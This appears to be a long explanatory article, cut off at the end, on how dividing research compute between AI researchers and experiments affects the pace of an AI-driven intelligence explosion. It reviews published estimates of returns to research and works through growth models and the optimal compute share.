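# Dividing compute between AI researchers and experiments: how it affects the speed of an intelligence explosion

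## What is the feedback loop, and which uses of compute compete in it?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems. That research needs labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement of researchers, and compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which researchers use to test their ideas. For most of the field's history, people supplied the labour and chips ran the experiments. Once AI systems supply the labour, both inputs draw on the same stock of chips, and a company has to decide how many chips run AI researchers and how many run experiments. That choice affects how fast the feedback loop can run.

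The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, reprint the passage. Writers date the paper anywhere from 1964 to 1966; Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, puts the first draft in April 1963 and the amended version in May 1964.)

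Good's argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, how long each round takes or what the machines need to do their research. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy analysed the question in terms of compute. He assumed that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 methods, and modelled how more chips and better methods close the gap between that amount and the compute available. His model has separate terms for the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that runs their experiments.

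### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose a researcher believes that a new way of ordering the training data would let a model reach the same ability with less computation. Proposing the idea and deciding to test it before other ideas takes thought but hardly any chips. The same is true of designing the test, which involves picking the size of the trial models, deciding what to compare them with, writing and debugging the code, and assembling a dataset. Chips then train one small model in the usual way and another in the new way, for hours or weeks. Interpreting the results takes thought again, because a gain in a small model may be noise or may vanish in a large one. If the gain looks real, the company builds the change into the training run of its next main model.

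*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, into ideas, design, running and analysis. The running stage mainly needs chips, but it also takes human work. The eight AI researchers and engineers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) described allocating compute between jobs, watching training runs for faults and tracking down network problems. They thought coding and debugging would be easier to automate than planning and interpretation. They spent relatively little of their time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

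The split also follows job titles. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assigns hypotheses, experimental design, the interpretation of surprises and compute allocation to research scientists. It assigns most coding, monitoring and bug-fixing to research engineers. An AI system that took over the scientists' whole job would therefore also make decisions about the chips it runs on.

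A successful turn of the cycle raises software efficiency (*A*), which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to a base year. If *A* has doubled since the base year, a company can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by *A*. A company that trains with ten times the base year's compute when *A* = 3 has thirty times the base year's effective compute. Davidson and colleagues use "software" to mean everything except the chips, including training algorithms, synthetic data, improvements made after the main training run and better ways of using compute while a model runs.

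### What changes when the researchers run on chips

A rise in *A* gives the company a better product. If its researchers are AI systems rather than humans, it also enlarges or improves the research staff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) puts this effect at the core of a feedback loop. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic are among the paper's 22 authors. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they expand the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems, and the cycle repeats. The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

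The gain can take two forms. If researchers find a way to run a model of fixed ability on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If they find a way to train a model of fixed ability on half the compute, the company can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, which makes each AI researcher better. The supplement to the September paper assumes that effective labour grows in proportion to *A* in both cases, but calls this assumption questionable in the second. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case gains in quality would increase effective labour more than proportionally. Nobody has settled how a single measure should weigh the two kinds of gain, so *A* is not precisely defined.

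AI running on chips already does research labour on a small scale. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly started more than 60 hours of coding-agent work a day, spread over several copies running at once.

Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that a single developer's AI workforce could match "at least millions" of top human researchers. They base this on the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's inference compute (the chips that run finished models rather than train new ones) can generate on the order of 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. If the second figure is wrong by up to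 a factor of ten in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate adapts an earlier one by the research institute Epoch AI, so the two are not independent. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, gives an estimate of about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens match a given amount of human work. A conversion based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, gives 80 million workers, while one based on the tokens that GPT-5 used for software tasks of known length gives 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's processing power gives only about 100,000. All of these figures are far more than the few thousand researchers a leading company employs.

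The September figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than present models. If it needs ten times as much, the workforce shrinks tenfold. The second is that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research, which leaves none for paying customers.

It also covers only the number of researchers, not the compute available for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in total (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit), with about 44% used for inference. That leaves some 620,000 for training and experiments together. Split among, say, 5,000 human researchers, that is more than 120 chips each. Split among 7 million AI researchers, it is about one chip for every eleven. In this example, the number of researchers grows more than a thousandfold while the compute for training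 and experiments stays the same.

Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore list compute for experiments among the frictions that could slow the loop, though they judge the evidence on it to be mixed. The other frictions are scarce training data, diminishing returns as the easy ideas run out, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs. But they also argue that if research were fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow by that factor.

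### The competing uses of compute

Other uses compete with experiments and AI researchers for compute. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, divides a leading company's compute among five uses.

| Use | What the chips do | Place in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (automation compute) | Run AI systems that design, code and analyse experiments | Supplies research labour |
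| Experiments (experiment compute) | Train and evaluate trial models | Tests ideas |
| Training (training compute) | Produce the models that the company will use or sell | Turns better software into a more capable model |
| Synthetic data | Run models to generate material for training | Feeds the training runs |
| Customers | Run finished models for outside users | Earns the money that buys chips |

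For 2027, Dean projected that 5–10% of the company's compute would go to running AI researchers, 35% to their experiments and 20% to synthetic data, with training and customers taking most of the rest. These were guesses from April 2025 that assumed the scenario's very fast progress, so they are weak evidence of how companies divide compute now. They do illustrate how a small share of compute could run a large workforce if the software is efficient enough. In Dean's projection, 6% of the company's compute runs about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed.

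The trade-off is between the first two rows, automation compute and experiment compute. Let *C* be their sum, called research compute, and let *s* be the share of it that runs AI researchers. Then *sC* goes to the researchers and (1 − *s*)*C* to their experiments. If *s* is close to zero, there are too few researchers to come up with good ideas and write the code. If *s* is close to one, there are many researchers but almost no compute to test their ideas. *C* excludes training compute, which enters the loop through effective compute. Synthetic data and customers affect the loop mainly by using compute that could otherwise go to *C*, though customers' payments also let *C* grow later.

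Whether a chip-hour counts as researcher or experiment compute depends on its purpose rather than the type of calculation. Testing a new design for an AI agent mostly means running a model, but it counts as an experiment because it is meant to show whether the design works. An AI researcher that launches a training trial uses both kinds of compute at once. Some of Owen's interviewees expected that the number of chips needed to run agents would limit automation, particularly if the agents ran their own machine-learning experiments.

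Some chips also can't be switched freely between the two uses. Dean expected AI researchers to run mostly on specialised inference chips, and calculated how many researchers there would be from memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Training depends more directly on raw processing speed. A company may therefore lose something by switching chips it bought for one purpose to the other, and a single share *s* doesn't account for that loss.

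Outsiders know little about how AI companies actually divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* repeats an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they split research spending among humans, experiments and AI labour, since nobody can properly estimate the strength of the feedback loop without those figures.

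### Software alone, or software and new chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI-made software improvements accelerate AI progress without additional hardware. Davidson and colleagues compare this feedback loop with two slower ones. In one, AI designs better chips; in the other, AI and robots produce more chips, including the mining and factory work this requires. They use "AI-technology explosion" for one that needs both better software and better chip designs, and "full-stack explosion" for one that also needs automated chip production. A software loop too weak to accelerate progress by itself could still do so in combination with the others.

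They expect the software loop to start first, partly because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to it, and partly because its delays are shortest. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements after training take much less time. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes far longer. Davidson and colleagues suggest it takes about twelve months to make as many chips as already exist, using the doubling time of Nvidia's AI chip revenue as a rough guide. New chip factories take years to build.

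In the strict software-only case, *C* is fixed except for compute that a company diverts from training or customers, so a chip used to run another AI researcher can't be used for experiments. With new hardware, compute for both AI researchers and experiments can grow. Real companies keep buying chips whether or not AI has designed them, so the strict case isolates one cause of progress but is unlikely to match any actual year.

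### Milestones on the way to superintelligence

Forecasters mark progress along the loop with milestones. The commonly used definitions come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and several include a compute budget. For example, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as AI that can replace a leading company's whole coding staff using 5% of the company's compute and keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without AI.

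The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers at the whole job. Besides coding, this takes research taste, the ability to choose experiments well and draw the right conclusions from them. *AI 2027* defined this milestone as the equivalent of the company's best researchers running 30 times as fast and in 30 times the number. The later model drops both multiples. It requires the system to meet the coding requirement and to match the best researchers' productivity while using 1% of the company's compute to choose and interpret experiments. Forecasts of this milestone made before and after the change therefore refer to different capabilities. The 5% and 1% are parts of the definitions, not estimates of the best value of *s*.

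Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. It applies the same rule to AI research alone to define an intermediate milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, and measures the gaps in standard deviations of human skill. If the best researcher in a company is three standard deviations above the median researcher, the AI must be nine above the median. No human population includes anyone that skilled, so the top of the scale is an extrapolation and may not measure anything definite.

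Forecasters often measure the distance between milestones in human-only research-years. One such year is the software progress that a leading company's human researchers would make in a year with fixed hardware and no AI help. The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than without it. At a constant multiplier of ten, five research-years of progress would take six months, but in the feedback loop the multiplier changes as the AI researchers improve.

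## When does the loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Better software provides extra research labour, which tends to accelerate progress, while the shortage of easy ideas slows it down. The loop speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is, and a short equation can compare them.

### The model, one term at a time

Forecasters usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity in a whole economy. For AI software it reads:

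d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *R*

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency (*A*) rises. *R* is research input, which will shortly split into labour and experiments, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, meaning the proportional gain per year:

growth rate of *A* = *A*<sup>−β</sup> × *R*

If research input never changed, the growth rate would fall as software improved. With β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* would lower the growth rate by about 24%, because 2<sup>−0.4</sup> is about 0.76. To hold the growth rate steady, a company would have to raise *R* by about 32% for every doubling of *A*.

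Research input depends on both labour and experiments:

*R* = labour<sup>α</sup> × experiments<sup>ζ</sup>

Here α measures the returns to labour and ζ the returns to experiment compute. The running example uses α = 0.3 and ζ = 0.6, which are round numbers, not estimates. With these values, doubling labour alone raises *R* by 23%, doubling experiments alone raises it by 52%, and doubling both raises it by 87%. The formula fixes the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1, so extra labour always helps a little, however scarce experiments are.

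Now let AI systems supply the labour, using a share *s* of a fixed stock of research compute *C*. If each chip supplies labour in proportion to *A*, labour equals *A* × *s* × *C*, and experiments get (1 − *s*) × *C*. Substituting both into the growth equation gives:

growth rate of *A* = *A*<sup>α−β</sup> × [*s*<sup>α</sup> × (1 − *s*)<sup>ζ</sup> × *C*<sup>α+ζ</sup>]

The expression in square brackets is constant as long as *C* and *s* are, so the growth rate changes only through *A*<sup>α−β</sup>. If α is greater than β, the growth rate rises. If α is smaller, it falls. If they are equal, it stays constant and *A* grows exponentially.

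The share *s* appears only inside the brackets. Dividing compute badly slows a company's progress at every stage, but if *s* is constant, it can't turn an accelerating loop into a fading one.

In the running example, α − β is −0.1, so the loop fades. After a 1,000-fold gain in *A*, the growth rate is about half its starting value (1,000<sup>−0.1</sup> ≈ 0.5).

Progress can still be very fast while the loop fades. Each doubling of *A* in this example takes only about 7% longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings (roughly a 1,000-fold gain) take about 14 months, compared with ten months at a steady rate. The growth rate may also jump sharply when AI systems take over the research. If the switch multiplied a company's research labour by 1,000 and left its experiments unchanged, the growth rate would rise about eightfold with α = 0.3. If that rate then halved over the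 next 1,000-fold gain, software would still be improving about four times as fast as it did under human researchers.

### Do software gains make experiments cheaper?

The equation so far measures experiments by the compute they use. Researchers care about the number of useful results, and better software may let them get more from the same compute. If a useful experiment means training a small model to a fixed level of ability, then doubling *A* halves the compute it needs, so the same chips can run twice as many. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of an AI system of GPT-3's size. If better algorithms made it possible to train one on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size.

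In that case, experiments equal *A* × (1 − *s*) × *C*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>α+ζ−β</sup>. The exponent in the running example rises from −0.1 to 0.5, so the loop speeds up instead of fading.

| | Useful experiments always need the same compute | Software gains make every useful experiment cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on *A* | α − β = −0.1 | α + ζ − β = 0.5 |
| Growth rate after a 1,000-fold gain in *A* | about half the starting rate | about 32 times the starting rate |
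| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month | about 14 months | about 3.3 months |

The chips, the researchers and the difficulty of finding ideas are the same in both columns. In the left column, only labour grows with *A*, and its exponent of 0.3 is too small to offset β. In the right column, labour and experiments both grow with *A*, and their exponents add up to 0.9, more than twice β.

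Eth and Davidson don't expect the formula to hold forever. If it did, the right column would give infinite software efficiency after about 3.4 months. But there is a limit to how capable an AI system a fixed stock of chips can run, so returns to research must eventually fall to zero. They see no reason for that limit to be just above the first AI systems that can do all the research, which leaves room for a long acceleration before the limit is reached.

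Which column is closer to the truth depends on the experiments researchers will need. Eth and Davidson note that researchers might learn little from trials with a model of GPT-3's size when the leading system is comparable to a hypothetical GPT-12, and might then need trials at the scale of a GPT-10. The left column applies if every useful experiment has to be near-frontier, using a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of such experiments however good the software gets.

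In the running example, the growth rate would hold steady if a 1,000-fold gain in *A* cut the compute needed for a useful experiment by a factor of only 3.2. Growth would accelerate with a larger cut and fade with a smaller one. The threshold is this low because α is only slightly below β and ζ is large. With a higher β, the compute per experiment would have to fall much further to prevent a fade.

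### How Eth and Davidson estimate returns to research

Nobody can observe α or β directly, so Eth and Davidson estimate returns to research (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all the work ever done in the field) doubles once. If labour is the only input that changes, *r* equals α/β, so *r* > 1 is the same as α > β. In the running example, *r* is 0.75.

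They explain the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. A company starts with enough chips to run one researcher. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need 3 months for the first and four researchers need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows. If those doublings instead take 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and just over a month, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

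Eth and Davidson calculate doubling times for different values of *r*, assuming the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With *r* = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together with the first, they give about a 30-fold gain in a little under a year. With *r* = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. They estimate very roughly that better software and more hardware were already improving leading AI systems about 64-fold a year. A loop with *r* = 0.7 could therefore keep progress somewhere near that pace for a year without any new chips.

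These timings assume that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months. But researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's efforts. The running example allows for this by setting α at 0.3 instead of 1, so each doubling takes only 7% longer than the last. With the same *r* of 0.75 and an α of 1, each would take 26% longer. *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on α.

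Estimating *r* from history requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance halved faster, about every 3.6 months from November 2021. But cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of that fall, so they settle on a halving time of about six months for both training and running.

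The estimates of *r* mostly rely on counts of people to measure research effort. Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, for example, counts people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the fields for which they have an estimate of *r*.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Why it may not carry over to AI research |
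|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Measures the cost of training models, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures savings of data, not of compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied don't use deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability (a standard type of logic problem) | 3.5 | Solvers don't usually use deep learning |
| Linear programming (a standard type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 | Solvers don't usually use deep learning |
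| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Compares algorithms with US programming jobs and computing degrees |

The image recognition estimate has a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4, so a fade is still possible. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and degrees. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this second figure.

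They then adjust their estimate of *r* upwards. Measures of training efficiency leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better software around the model. Counting these could up to double *r*. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, could plausibly double it again. With these adjustments, their best guess is that *r* lies between about 1 and 4. The two largest adjustments are matters of judgement, so the measured evidence is weaker than that range suggests.

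### Separating labour from growing compute

The larger difficulty is that AI companies hired more researchers over the period the data cover and also gave them far more chips for experiments. Dividing software progress by the growth in researchers alone therefore credits researchers with gains that came from the extra experiments.

The model shows how large the error can be. When *A*, labour and experiment compute all grow at steady rates, the analyst's measured value is:

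measured *r* = α/β + (ζ/β) × (growth rate of experiment compute ÷ growth rate of labour)

From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, so compute doubled roughly 1.5 times for every doubling of staff. With the running example's values, the analyst would measure an *r* of about 3 and predict an explosion. If the company then stopped adding chips and experiments didn't come to need less compute, only the first term would remain. The true *r* for labour alone would be 0.75, and the loop would fade.

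Eth and Davidson acknowledge the problem and lower their estimate to about 0.5–2 for constant hardware. This reduction is also a judgement, because no statistical method can cleanly separate two inputs that have always risen together. With the lower range, the loop could still either speed up or fade.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose 2025 article for Epoch AI supplied the OpenAI growth rates above, criticise this whole body of evidence, including their own estimates. Their central estimates are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports ranges of 0.73–2.09 and 1.07–3.21, respectively. Taken at face value, the language-model estimate is the most favourable to an explosion of any from deep learning.

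Ho and Whitfill first object to how researchers measure effort. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, most language models use residual connections, a kind of shortcut between the layers of a neural network, which owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*. But ideas from outside the leading companies may contribute less if they don't work at the largest scale.

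The data on software progress are also limited. Analysts mostly have an average growth rate over many years, so they assume the rate was constant. But models trained to reason at length before answering may have sped progress up.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation applies to such an extreme case. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas AI research labour could grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work can happen at once, so with enough researchers it would predict almost any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

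They make a separate estimate from OpenAI's growth rates, counting both labour and chips as inputs. They weight the two by their shares of research spending, about one third for labour and two thirds for compute. Economists often use spending shares this way, but the method is valid only if markets are competitive. In the running example, ζ is likewise twice as large as α. With these weights, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year and software efficiency grew about threefold, which gives a return of about 0.96 to labour and experiments combined.

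If experiment compute then stops growing, only the third of the return that comes from labour remains. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which leaves all of them below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one based on OpenAI's growth rates from 0.96 to 0.32.

Eth and Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute is the natural objection to dividing by three. The division is right only if a fixed stock of chips keeps yielding the same number of useful experiments. If software gains reduce the compute needed for all experiments, both inputs grow with *A* and the undivided figures apply. Two of the three figures are then above 1, and the third is just below it. The third may be too low because it leaves out improvements made after training. Ho and Whitfill's figures are thus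 consistent with either an explosion or a fade, depending on whether software gains let the same chips run more useful experiments, which their data can't test.

Experiments would address the cause of the disagreement more directly than another analysis of historical trends. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the software. Researchers could also check how often improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, and how much of past progress came from better data. However, few organisations could test whether ideas work at the largest scale, because that takes as much compute as training a leading model.

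Epoch AI has also made a stronger objection: if labour and experiments substitute poorly for each other (σ below 1), any acceleration ends once compute becomes the bottleneck (quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*).

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

All the estimates so far assume that a better AI researcher is equivalent to some larger number of ordinary ones. Eth and Davidson build this into their units by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, shares Chan, Winter and colleagues' doubt that numbers can substitute for quality, and builds a model that drops this assumption for research as a whole.

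Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Unusually, if an AI system that already writes code starts writing better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts the improvement as efficiency. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that previously needed a human.

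In this model, the number of human researchers and the compute for running AI researchers both stay fixed. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one does little to make up for leaving another undone. Under these assumptions, a software intelligence explosion happens only if both kinds of progress are fast enough.

Suppose only efficiency improves. AI labour becomes very cheap on the tasks it can do, but humans still have to do the rest, and those tasks hold everything up. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed:

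human-only output ÷ (share of tasks still needing humans)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If it can do 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times. Once output reaches the ceiling, cheaper AI labour makes no difference until AI can do more of the remaining tasks.

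Suppose instead that only capability improves. AI can take on more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less AI labour. The company's total human and AI labour stays the same while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again.

Tadepalli therefore has two versions of *r*, and both must exceed 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The condition that they exceed 1 is the same as α > β if the labour from each chip grows in proportion to *A*. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

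The efficiency estimate combines four sources. The most direct one, based on the prices of openly available models, suggests that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) after removing the effect of better hardware. At the other extreme, a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations attributes most of the gain since 2012 to changes that depend on the scale of training. Changes that work equally well at any scale contributed only about 9% a year. If that is right, past efficiency trends may be a poor guide to progress once training compute stops growing. From all four sources, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew 2.4-fold, which puts efficiency returns at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

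Tadepalli estimates capability returns using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more training compute. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

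That figure assumes that AI research tasks have roughly the same spread of lengths as METR's tasks, and that length is a good measure of how hard a task is for AI. The length data are also uncertain, and Tadepalli's range for them alone implies that doubling the time horizon could automate anywhere from 30% to 73% of the remaining human work.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them and capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49%, and those combinations produced a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are wide, the data are poor and the choice of distributions affects the result. A more reliable finding is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of cases, so the compute needed to run AI researchers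 is more likely to limit the loop than the range of tasks they can do. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest progress, but happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The model omits some possible causes of an explosion. In the model, some tasks always remain for humans, so it doesn't apply after full automation. AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, though other forecasters expect such superhuman research taste to drive much of the acceleration.

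Tadepalli also leaves experiment compute out of the model, and calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The efficiency estimate therefore has the same problem as the earlier ones, because it divides past progress by the growth in staff alone. Counting experiments as an input, with Ho and Whitfill's weights and growth rates, lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.8 if software gains reduce the compute needed per experiment as fast as they reduce the compute needed per AI researcher. If the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall at all, returns are about 0.27, and even the fastest efficiency growth in Tadepalli's range raises them only to about 0.6.

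## What is the best division of compute between AI researchers and experiments?

The share of research compute used to run AI researchers (*s*) affects the loop's speed, and a simple test identifies the share that makes it fastest. All the calculations below use made-up round numbers for illustration and are not forecasts.

### A test for the best share

Suppose a company has 900 research chips and uses 45 of them (5%) to run AI researchers. As in the running example, α is 0.3 and ζ is 0.6. Moving one chip from experiments to researchers increases labour by about 2.2%, which raises research input (*R*) by about 0.7%. It also reduces experiment compute by about 0.12%, which lowers *R* by only 0.07%, so the move is worthwhile. Each further chip adds a smaller percentage to labour and takes a larger percentage from experiments. Once 300 chips run researchers and 600 run experiments, the gain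 and loss in *R* from moving another chip are both about 0.1%, so this division maximises *R*.

The test is therefore that moving one chip from either use to the other must leave the pace of progress unchanged. For *R* = labour<sup>α</sup> × experiments<sup>ζ</sup>, this means:

α/*s* = ζ/(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives the best share:

*s*\* = α/(α + ζ)

In the running example, *s*\* is 0.3/0.9, or one third.

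Software efficiency (*A*) doesn't appear in the formula. When *A* doubles, every chip that runs AI researchers supplies twice as much labour, but adding 1% more of those chips still adds 1% more labour. So even a 1,000-fold gain in *A* doesn't change the best share. The best share also stays the same if software gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, because that multiplies the number of experiments by a factor that doesn't depend on *s*.

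*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a version of this rule holds for spending. A company that minimises its costs spends on each research input in proportion to that input's elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1%. AI researchers and experiments use the same chips at the same price, so their shares of spending are also their shares of compute.

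The rule also gives a rough way to estimate *s*\* from past budgets. If AI labour took over the role of human labour, the spending weights that Ho and Whitfill use would again imply a best share of one third. This assumes that companies were dividing their budgets well. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if they weren't, the budgets only show what the companies believed about the value of each input. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much of companies' research spending goes to running AI researchers, so there is no direct evidence from AI labour yet.

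The formula also assumes that AI systems supply all the labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead add AI labour to the labour of a fixed human staff. Applying the one-chip test to that sum gives a lower share:

*s*\* = (α − ζ*h*)/(α + ζ)

Here *h* is the size of the human staff divided by the size of the AI workforce the company could run if it used all its research compute on AI researchers. In the running example, the best share of compute for AI researchers is zero until that potential workforce is twice the size of the human staff. The best share is about 17% when the workforce is four times as large as the staff, and 33% when it is 100 times as large. A company should therefore expect its best share to rise as AI researchers become competitive with humans, and then level off.

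### What a wrong share costs

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general formula for how long software takes to reach a given level. Each small gain in *A* takes an amount of time equal to the gain divided by the speed of progress at that point. Adding up those times from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to a target *A*<sub>1</sub> gives the total:

time = ∫ d*A* / (speed of progress at *A*), from *A*<sub>0</sub> to *A*<sub>1</sub>

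In the model with σ = 1, the speed at every level contains the same factor, *s*<sup>α</sup> × (1 − *s*)<sup>ζ</sup>. If *s* stays constant, the factor comes outside the integral:

time to any software level ∝ 1/[*s*<sup>α</sup> × (1 − *s*)<sup>ζ</sup>]

A poor share therefore lengthens the time to every milestone by the same proportion. In this model, today's division affects the future only through *A*, so a company can't gain by accepting slower progress now in exchange for faster progress later. The share that gives the fastest progress now also reaches any later level of software soonest.

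With α = 0.3 and ζ = 0.6, the factor is about 0.564 at the best share and 0.395 at 5%. Holding *s* at 5% therefore gives 70% of the best pace, and every milestone takes 1.43 times as long.

| Share running AI researchers | Pace compared with the best | Time to any software level compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 2.26 times |
| 5% | 70% | 1.43 times |
| 10% | 83% | 1.20 times |
| 20% | 96% | 1.04 times |
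| 33% | 100% | 1.00 times |
| 50% | 95% | 1.05 times |
| 80% | 63% | 1.58 times |

Any share from 20% to 50% gives a pace within about 5% of the best, so a company doesn't need to know α and ζ precisely. If the true values were reversed, with α at 0.6 and ζ at 0.3, the best share would be two thirds, but a company that kept *s* at one third would still progress at 81% of the best pace.

The delay in months depends on how fast the loop runs. In the earlier example, ten doublings took about 14 months when the compute needed per experiment stayed fixed and 3.3 months when it fell. If those are the times at the best share, a 5% share lengthens them to 20 and 4.7 months. So whether experiments come to need less compute matters much more here than whether the company uses 5% or 33% of its research compute for AI researchers.

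### How the best share changes as software improves

The best share is constant only because the formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1. A more general formula lets σ take other values:

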